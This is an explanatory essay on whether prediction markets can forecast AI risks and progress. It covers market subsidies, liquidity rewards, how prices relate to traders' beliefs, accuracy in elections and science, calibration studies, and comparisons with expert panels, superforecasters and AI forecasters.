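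A larger *b* makes more investigation worthwhile. If *b* is $10,000, every amount in Carol's example is ten times as large. The sponsor risks $6,931, and Carol expects to make $3,681 from the same discovery but must put up $16,094. If the investigation costs her $2,000 in lost earnings, she can expect to come out ahead only in the larger market.

This gets expensive for the small probabilities that matter in AI safety. Suppose the sponsor starts a market on some disaster at 1%, and Carol discovers that the true chance is 2%, twice the market's estimate. With *b* = $1,000, she can expect to earn only about $4. For her to expect $368, *b* would have to be about $94,000. The sponsor's maximum loss would also be larger than *b* ln *n*, because the market no longer starts with equal prices. The sponsor would lose the maximum, *b* ln 100 or about $433,000, if traders became certain of the disaster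 before it happened. If the sponsor's 1% is a fair starting estimate, Hanson's formula gives an expected cost of at most about $5,300, but a charity would still need to be able to pay the $433,000.

The big exchanges no longer use automatic market makers. Polymarket began with one and switched to an order book, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this switch as typical once a market has enough traders. An automatic market maker is worth its cost when traders are scarce, as they are for most AI safety questions.

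### Paying for liquidity on today's exchanges

A sponsor can improve an order book by posting its own offers to buy and sell, but it then takes on the market maker's risk of trading with people like Carol. The sponsor can instead pay other people to post offers, which is mainly what Polymarket and Kalshi arrange.

Polymarket introduced sponsored rewards in February 2026. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 and sets a $100 daily limit, which pays for ten days of rewards. The sponsor earns nothing from the arrangement itself.

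Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* explains how traders divide the money. The exchange checks the order book once a minute, at a random moment, and gives each standing offer a score of

((*v* − *s*) / *v*)² × size

where *s* is the offer's distance from the midpoint and *v* is the largest distance that qualifies. If *v* is 3 cents, an offer for 100 contracts scores 44 when it is 1 cent from the midpoint and 11 when it is 2 cents away. When the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents, a trader must post offers on both sides to score anything. This rule would apply to most contracts on AI disasters, and it prevents people from collecting rewards just for offering to bet that nothing will happen.

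Kalshi has a similar scheme, the *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which checks the order book every second and pays between $1 and $1,000 per market each day. It pays nothing for moments when either side has too few contracts on offer. For some groups of contracts, Kalshi also holds auctions in which trading firms state the least they would accept to keep posting offers. The groups listed in Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* in June 2026 covered weather, commodities, cryptocurrencies, music streams and what Donald Trump says, but not AI.

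Market makers earn these rewards for making offers, whether or not the price is accurate. The rewards can still encourage research indirectly. If they had led market makers to offer ten times as many contracts at each price in the first example, Carol could have expected to gain $1,180 from her week of reading instead of $118. Market makers would have lost more to her, and the rewards would have compensated them. With an LMSR, by contrast, the sponsor's money goes to traders who improve the forecast, and the formula's offers can't be cancelled when Carol arrives. *Who Aggregates Information?* finds, in a theoretical model, that informed traders prefer the LMSR when both kinds of market are available.

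Rewards for market makers can make a market's price harder to move, as an accident on Polymarket showed. On 17 February 2026, a sponsor put about $70,000 in rewards into the market "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?", by mistake according to *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026). Telonex, a company that sells market data, found in *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* that the quantity on offer at the best prices rose 23.5-fold. The number of active market makers rose from 302 to 639 in two days. Pushing the price up by a cent became about eight times as expensive, and pushing it down by a cent about thirteen times.

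The market became much harder to move, but people seem to have learned nothing about the Second Coming, because there was nothing to research. A sponsor of AI safety markets should therefore consider whether people can research a question, as well as how many contracts are on offer. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) even found smaller forecasting errors in markets with wider gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices. It attributes this to specialists, who dominate the obscure markets where wide gaps are common, so the finding doesn't mean that rewards make forecasts worse.

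The Polymarket trader's request for $30 a day in rewards on each of ten AI markets comes to about $5,500 per market over six months. An LMSR that started at 50% and had the same $5,500 as its maximum loss could have *b* ≈ $7,900. Somebody who discovered that the right figure was 10% could then expect to earn about $2,900. The rewards would all be spent after six months even if nobody learned anything, whereas the LMSR's sponsor would lose nothing if the price never moved. But somebody would need to run the LMSR, and Polymarket already has traders.

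Sponsors may also have motives other than curiosity. Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* describes a trader who wants to place a $50,000 bet in a thin market and pays $100 in rewards to attract people to bet against. If the trader knows something these market makers don't, the rewards draw them into bets they will probably lose. Other people may trade with themselves or arrange trades in advance to collect rewards. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the American regulator has told exchanges to watch for this.

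### When the price is not the average belief

Even in a market with plenty of traders and honest sponsors, the price may not equal the traders' average belief. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how large the difference could be if traders ignore risk and bet all the money they have set aside for betting.

If ten traders think an AI disaster has a 30% chance and ninety think it has a 2% chance, their average belief is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. But if each trader has $100 and spends all of it, the market settles at 10 cents, more than twice the average belief. At that price, the ten worried traders spend their $1,000 on 10,000 YES contracts, and the other ninety spend their $9,000 on 10,000 NO contracts at 90 cents each, so every buyer has a match.

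In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money held by people whose belief is above the price. From a price *p*, we can infer only that the average belief is between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². The average could be anything from 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, and anything from 1% to 19% at 10 cents. The range is narrower in percentage points when prices are near zero, so Manski describes those prices as more informative, but a government would prepare very differently for a 1% chance of disaster than for a 19% chance.

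Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything they have. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom losing half their money hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

*y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

A trader with wealth *w* and belief *b* who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth buys *w*(*b* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) YES contracts at price *p*, and buys NO if this number is negative. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the purchases of YES and NO balance when *p* equals the average belief. In the example, the price would be 4.8 cents. Each worried trader would stake about $26 and each of the others about $58, rather than the full $100.

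Manski accepted this result but noted that other attitudes to risk produce other prices. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average belief. They also compared market prices with 1.4 million forecasts from a contest on American football games, and found that the prices were close to the average forecasts, though slightly more extreme. This evidence suggests that Manski's case poorly describes ordinary markets.

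Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable estimates of probability when they are near $0 or $1 and when traders disagree widely. Both conditions would probably apply to a market on an AI catastrophe. It is also uncertain whether the price would be too high or too low. Traders who don't mind risk push prices towards 50 cents, which exaggerates small dangers, while very cautious traders push them towards $0 or $1.

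Wealthier traders have more influence on the price in either model. If the ten worried traders had $1,000 each instead of $100, the price under logarithmic utility would rise from 4.8 cents to 16.7 cents, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. The extra weight may improve the forecast if people became rich by forecasting well, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest. But someone who made a fortune from AI shares gets the same extra weight and may be no better at judging whether an AI system is safe.

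Hedging can also move the price away from what traders believe. A company that would lose millions if the government halted AI training might pay 15 cents for a contract on a halt even if it thinks the chance of one is only 10%, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Speculators can profit by selling to the company, which pushes the price back down, but they will stop when the remaining profit no longer justifies the risk. Hedgers bring in money that better-informed traders can win, but when most hedgers want the same side of a contract, they make its price a less accurate measure of what people believe.

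## How accurate have prediction markets been?

A price can differ from what traders believe on average and still be a good forecast, so we have to check prices against outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from elections because they have a fixed date and a clear winner, they attract a lot of betting, and we can compare the prices with polls.

The Iowa Electronic Markets offer a contract that pays out in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so its price is a forecast of that share. Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared these prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that they found the market closer than the poll to the final outcome 74% of the time, with an average error of 1.33 percentage points on the eve of the election. The market also beat the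 polls more than 100 days before the vote.

The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected to comparing market prices with raw polls, because a poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price forecasts how they will vote on election day. Suppose a candidate reaches 58% in the polls just after a party convention. Such leads usually shrink, so someone who follows elections might forecast 53%. If the candidate finishes on 52%, the raw poll was off by six points, but that forecast was off by only one. When Erikson and Wlezien discounted poll leads in this way, forecasts based on the polls were more accurate than the Iowa market.

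### The 2024 election

A fairer rival is a statistical model that turns polls into a probability of winning. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared several such models with market prices during the last month of the 2024 campaign, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. They calculated a Brier score for each forecaster on each day and averaged the results (lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25):

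| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

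Polymarket's large lead in the presidential column rests on a single event. Polymarket gave Donald Trump an average chance of 59.5%, the models gave him 50% or 51%, and he won. If Kamala Harris had won, the same Polymarket prices would have scored about 0.35, and every model would have beaten them. Trump's victory was only about 1.2 times as likely if his true chance was 59.5% as if it was 50% (0.595 / 0.50), so it is weak evidence that the market forecast better. The battleground states add less evidence than their number suggests, because Trump won all seven and whichever forecaster rated his chances highest was bound to score well in most of them.

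Polymarket's lead over Kalshi is also hard to interpret. During the campaign, one trader used several accounts to build up a bet of more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket, where Trump's price averaged 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi. Trump won, so the trader's bet may have improved Polymarket's score, but Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the price gap it caused.

Crane and Strumpf also tested whether trading on each model's forecasts would have made money on Kalshi. Their hypothetical trader buys one contract a day on whichever side the model gives a higher probability than the market does. In the presidential race, the trader would have lost between 92 cents and a dollar per dollar staked, mostly by buying Harris contracts that looked cheap. In the Senate races, the trader would have gained 5 cents per dollar using FiveThirtyEight's model and lost 7 using The Economist's.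 The Senate results are more informative because they cover 19 races, and in those races the best model and the markets performed almost equally well.

In the House districts, by contrast, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were more accurate than Kalshi's prices in 20 of 24 races, and a trader who bet on those forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than the score for predicting 50% every time. Kalshi opened the 24 contracts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, an average of less than $10,000 each. A lack of money would explain the poor result, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that six days are too few to rule out bad luck.

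PredictIt's score is consistent with the same explanation. The site limited each trader to $850 per contract, so a trader who spotted a wrong price couldn't bet enough to correct it. It predicted the presidential race less accurately than every market without such a limit.

The traders were not representative of the electorate. On Kalshi, 86% were male and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris, but traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. So a market doesn't need a representative crowd if enough of its money comes from people trying to make a profit. Even in busy markets, it is normal for a small group to do most of the trading. In markets on the 2026 congressional races, 1% of the wallets (trading accounts on a blockchain) controlled 68% of the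 volume, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026).

### The 2026 midterms

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Polymarket claimed 98.4% accuracy and Kalshi claimed 98%. Both figures are the share of decided races that the favourite won. UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* quotes Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who objected that these early counts left out undecided races and that many of the rest had been easy to predict. The measure also counts a win by a 51% favourite the same as a win by a 99% favourite.

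A market can easily get a high score when accuracy means how often the favourite wins. Three months before the vote, Kalshi's favourites were wrong in 25 House races, according to WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026). If Kalshi had a favourite in all 435 districts, it could still have claimed 94% accuracy. The score also depends on which races are counted. In June 2026, Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, a tracker that compares elections listed on both exchanges, showed that the favourite on the day before the vote had won 85.9% of the time.

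Newspapers tend to report the misses. *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Darline Graham a 70% chance of winning South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost. Fortune (2026) listed two candidates who lost primaries earlier in the year after traders gave them about a 75% chance. Some misses are expected at such prices, but the South Carolina miss shows that the exchanges can be wrong together. Traders watch both sites and buy wherever a contract is cheaper, so we should treat agreement between the two as little more than one forecast.

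Two poll-based models, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne, did slightly better than the markets on control of Congress, but most other models did worse. G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, published a comparison two days after the 2026 election. The final chance of a Democratic Senate was 82% in Silver Bulletin, 79% in FiftyPlusOne, 76% on Polymarket and 75.5% on Kalshi, while The Economist put it at about even. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on all 95 days from the start of August, for both the House and the Senate.

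Morris was scoring his own forecasts, and the 95 days have the same weakness as the 30 days in 2024, because each chamber had only one outcome. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher probability of winning each chamber than Kalshi did every day, so their victory guaranteed it the better score on every day. The markets were more confident than the models in the winning side in 2024, but the leading models were more confident in 2026, and two elections are too few to show which method is better.

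Individual races provide more data. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the election with forecasts from FLIPR, Silver Bulletin's model, in 415 House races. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and FLIPR 0.0285. These scores are far lower than those for House districts in 2024 because most of the seats were safe. In 289 of the races, the two forecasts were almost equally good. McClure estimated that the gap was about 1.5 times its standard error, so luck could easily explain it. That figure is probably too high, because it treats each district as independent, while a national swing moves hundreds of them at once.

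The markets also did better on the size of the victory. Kalshi's traders gave a 28% chance that Democrats would win more than 250 House seats, and FiftyPlusOne gave a 10% chance of at least 255. Democrats were on track to win about 255. On election night, Kalshi's price for a Democratic Senate rose from 75 to 88 cents between 6 and 7 p.m., while television anchors were still far from making any major calls.

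Nate Silver, who created Silver Bulletin and has advised Polymarket, complained that the exchanges were taking credit for other people's work because "the polls and models provided the direction". Thomas reports his complaint in *Prediction Markets Scored 'Huge Win' on Election Night, Says Bloomberg's Joe Weisenthal*, written for Benzinga, a news site with a Kalshi data agreement. The complaint is reasonable, because traders can read every model before they bet. A market ought therefore to do at least as well as the models, and its record in elections partly reflects the quality of the polling. Traders in a market on a subject that nobody measures would not have such data to use.

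### Science and economics

Researchers have also tried markets on a question closer to expert assessment: whether a published scientific finding will hold up when the experiment is repeated. In 2015 the economist Anna Dreber and colleagues opened markets on 44 psychology findings and invited researchers to trade with money the organizers provided. The markets correctly predicted the results of 71% of the 41 repeat experiments finished in time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading began.

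That advantage over a survey mostly disappeared with more data. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings in the social sciences. The markets favoured the right result 73% of the time. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer. Scientists evidently knew a good deal about which findings were weak, and an organizer could have learned most of it by averaging their survey answers.

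Economic statistics show a similar pattern. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright in which Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as Bloomberg's survey of economists. Klement's *Can prediction markets predict?* describes Kalshi's economic forecasts as unbiased and informative, though not necessarily better than others. Professional forecasters already cover these figures thoroughly, so traders have little room to improve on their forecasts except by reacting faster.

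### What 353 million trades show

Studies of single elections have too few outcomes to test calibration properly. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, and compared the price of each trade with what happened. The method works with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. For each group of trades, Le fitted the line

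log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices are perfectly calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so that favourites are too cheap and longshots, the unlikely outcomes, are too expensive. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of Le's values of *b* for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours left | 2–7 days left | Over a month left |
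|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Longshots with more than a month to go were overpriced in every subject except entertainment. In sports, for example, if we ignore *a*, a 10-cent contract corresponds to a chance of about 9% in its last day but about 2% with over a month to go.

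Le does not establish the cause. One likely contributor is that correcting a price can tie up a trader's money for years. A trader who is sure that a 5-cent contract will pay nothing can buy NO at 95 cents and collect $1, but if the contract has two years to run, the return is only 2.6% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, the trader may do better with a savings account and leave the price uncorrected.

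On Kalshi, prices for political contracts were too close to 50% at nearly every time horizon. Political contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69%. Across all prices, the average gap between price and payout frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and between 0.7 and 2.2 points in the other five subjects. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

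Politics still had the best Brier score of the six subjects, at 0.119, which is consistent with the good election results. Political traders were good at telling which events would happen, but their prices were too close to 50%. Readers can correct for this by moving the price further from 50%. Le estimates that a 70-cent political contract with a week to go implies a probability of about 83%.

The largest political trades on Kalshi were made at the prices furthest from the truth, contrary to what theory would suggest. For trades of more than 100 contracts, *b* was 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Sports trades showed no such pattern, and the evidence for it on Polymarket was too weak to rely on.

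These results are less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades may depend on the same election. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error became roughly 50 times as large. About half of the variation in *b* was noise.

Le also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where contracts on AI disasters would often trade. The study had no category for AI, and technology launches on Polymarket fell into a large group labelled "Other". Le's model predicted calibration poorly for subjects it had not been fitted to. It would therefore be unsafe to apply the correction for politics or sports to a market on AI accidents.

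### Does more money make prices more accurate?

The exchanges say that markets with more trading are more accurate. An Asterisk article on whether prediction markets are useful tested this claim on markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its writer, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, excluded sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other subjects, then used AI tools to pick out 6,797 markets that could be useful to somebody. Of these, 5,703 had been settled. The test compared trading volume with accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before each market closed.

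Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. The writer suggests that popular questions attract uninformed traders first and experts later. Another possible explanation is that high volume often comes from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. Even in the longer markets, higher volume may not have caused the greater accuracy, because people may prefer to bet on questions about which there is plenty of information.

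The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving. The exchanges as a whole kept growing, but the growth was in other markets. Monthly volume in useful markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026, while the median market's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000.

Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets show that forecasts can miss badly when hardly anyone trades. From July 2021 the exchange listed weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations, the sort public health experts had asked for. They drew an average of $8,000 each. One asked whether Germany would report more than 35,000 cases for the week ending 28 December. Traders gave this a 3% chance a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it happened. Few people foresaw Omicron, so a market with more money in it might have been wrong too, but the same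 series had several other big misses, according to the article.

The article found a better supply of markets on wars and other dangers, with 2,821 markets and a median volume of $82,000. Most of that trading happens after a danger is already in the news. The article found evidence that markets help people follow a known risk, but none that they detect a new one.

### Which questions suit a market?

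Prediction markets have been most accurate on questions that recur often, close within days or weeks, attract traders who can profit from research, and have undisputed outcomes. No single feature is enough. The COVID-19 questions were weekly and clearly worded, but thinly traded. Kalshi settles thousands of weather contracts, yet weather prices were still too extreme in the final hours.

The evidence on clear settlement is mostly indirect, because Le and the election studies could score only contracts with a definite outcome. By the end of 2025, 99.5% of Kalshi's weather contracts past their closing date had a definite outcome, compared with 94.1% of its political contracts. The published accuracy figures therefore leave out many of the disputes that would worry someone relying on an AI safety market.

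Some AI questions fit the description fairly well. In dozens of markets, people bet on which company will have the top-rated model on a certain date. These markets have drawn about $25 million, and a public ranking settles them. Kalshi's contract on a safety pause fits much less well because it is thinly traded and loosely worded.

Contracts on AI disasters would be the hardest to check for accuracy, because they would run for years and almost always resolve NO. Suppose an exchange listed 50 of them at 2 cents each. If the price is right, about one will pay out, and if the true risk is twice as high, about two will. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 500 contracts, about 10 would pay out in the first case and 20 in the second, enough to tell the two apart.

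## How do markets compare with other forecasts about AI?

Someone who wants the probability of an AI event can survey experts, average the answers of people with good forecasting records, or ask an AI system. None of these methods requires traders to put up money, so a market is worth running only if it is more accurate or offers something the others lack.

### Trading compared with asking

The best direct comparison comes from forecasting tournaments on world politics, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, covers two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned some people to trade in a market and others to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Without random assignment, any difference in accuracy might have arisen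 only because better forecasters chose to trade. They ranked the traders by their earnings and everyone else by Brier score.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had forecast well before, then recalibrated the result.

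Recalibration is useful because an average is often too cautious. Suppose five people each have a different piece of evidence, and each says 70%. The average is 70%, but somebody who had all five pieces would probably be more confident. A common correction replaces the average *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* is a number chosen to fit earlier questions. If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

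A market roughly makes all three changes by itself, because the latest trade sets the price, good forecasters gain more money to trade with, and confident people bet more. Statistical methods can do this better when they have many settled questions to learn from, as they did in these tournaments, but there are far fewer settled questions about AI accidents.

The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. This is a concern for AI safety markets because many of their contracts would run for years. However, the traders were competing for rankings, so the result may not fully apply to exchanges where a correct bet can earn thousands of dollars.

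A sponsor can also combine markets with polls. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's own stated probabilities gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, because the prices did not reflect everything people knew. An AI safety market could ask its traders for their probabilities at almost no extra cost.

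### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The intelligence tournaments also identified superforecasters, people whose forecasts had proved unusually accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. The tournament ran from June to October, so the forecasts were final a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

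The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. It could not score the longest-range questions until 2100, so on those it rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled if they assumed that AI would match human abilities, or transform the economy, by 2070. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how powerful AI would become.

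The discussions changed few minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that they lasted nearly three months but mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Many of the superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was another round of the hype that had disappointed people before.

The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members worry a great deal about AI. The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked the public about the chance of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

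We can't yet score the forecasts for 2100, but the tournament also had short-term questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later found that participants had underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters most of all. On three of the questions, participants forecast how well the best AI would do by June 2025 on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Experts had given the results that AI achieved chances of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across these questions and a fourth, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the average chance given to the actual results was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* repeats these averages.

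This does not show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. But the superforecasters' own estimates of the danger rose sharply when they assumed faster progress. If they underestimated the speed of progress, their 0.38% estimate was probably too low by their own reasoning.

### A panel that answers every month

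The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include more than 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

A panel can reveal forecasters' reasoning and how much they disagree, which a price can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) draws on 1.7 million words of written explanations. It also separates individual experts' uncertainty from disagreement among them, and each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. A price combines the two, so it could be 10 cents either because everybody thought the chance was 10% or because a few people were nearly certain and most thought the event impossible.

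The panel has also come to expect faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had about nine months earlier. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's benchmark by 2028. By July, AI was doing about as well as superforecasters on that benchmark.

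Survey errors can be easy to miss. One question from the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress, but the institute at first reported their answers as the probabilities of the events themselves. Comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised the report after readers objected. Traders have more reason to notice such mistakes, because a question's exact wording determines whether they get paid.

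In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and they have an obvious commercial reason to be. If they said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18.

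The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a public survey about AI in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that several years of underestimates of AI progress may amount to one large mistake, because AI's different abilities tend to improve together. It also raises the possibility that superforecasters' usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past, works badly for AI.

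### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, by showing that the equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up". The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Markets, forecasting sites and experts had all tried to predict this event.

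Metaculus users had already forecast three versions of an AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) set a deadline of July 2025. In *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI*, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would be responsible for the next solution, whenever it came. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. People could trade play money on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, or real money on a Kalshi contract reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) also put a question to 277 experts on its panel.

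| Forecast | Date | People | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearthis and Caracoa | Before July 2025 | 73 | AI solves a problem before July 2025 | 1% |
| Expert panel | Aug–Sept 2025 | 277 | AI solves one, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% |
| isinlor | Nov 2025 | – | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | 117 | AI solves one by the end of 2027 or 2028 | 27% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 17 | AI solves one independently, with publication | Median date December 2035 |
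| Kalshi | June 2026 | – | Clay awards a prize before 2027 | 3% |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | – | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The 1% forecast was a success, since no AI solved a problem before July 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records a worse forecast by the AI researcher Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one that year. The 5% forecast reported by Astral Codex Ten was made only months before the solution and was far too low.

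The other forecasts have different deadlines, but we can compare some of them by assuming the same chance *h* of the event each year, which makes the chance over *n* years 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The experts' 60% over about 14 years implies a yearly chance of about 6%. Manifold's 27% implies about 18% a year if the market's deadline was the end of 2027, when it was due to close, or about 11% if the deadline was the end of 2028, as its title states.

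On this rough measure, the 117 traders in a play-money market expected a solution sooner than the experts did, even though the experts' question also counted solutions where AI only helped. But the traders had about eight more months of evidence. The assumption is also unfair to the experts, who may have thought most of the chance lay in later years, when AI would be better. We can't judge which method is better from a single event.

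Kalshi's traders were betting on a different event, because their contract pays only when the Clay institute officially awards a prize. According to MathWorld, the institute won't consider a solution until it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The 3% price for an award before 2027 may therefore prove accurate, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. Anyone who read the price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

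The same rule suggests that another Kalshi price was too high in June 2026, when traders gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Only a solution published by the end of 2025 could have qualified in time, and mathematicians had not accepted any such solution. A trader who bought NO at 87 cents could have expected a profit of about 15% in a year and a half, if Clay kept to its rules and enough contracts were available at that price.

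### How good are AI forecasters?

AI forecasters are systems that search for information about a question and estimate a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench, a set of questions only about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and the rest come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and another forecasting site.

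AI has improved quickly on these questions. In summer 2024, the best model had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the public's median forecast, according to Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. By October 2025, the best model had overtaken the public but still trailed the superforecasters by 0.101 to 0.081, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported. (The later scores allow for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.)

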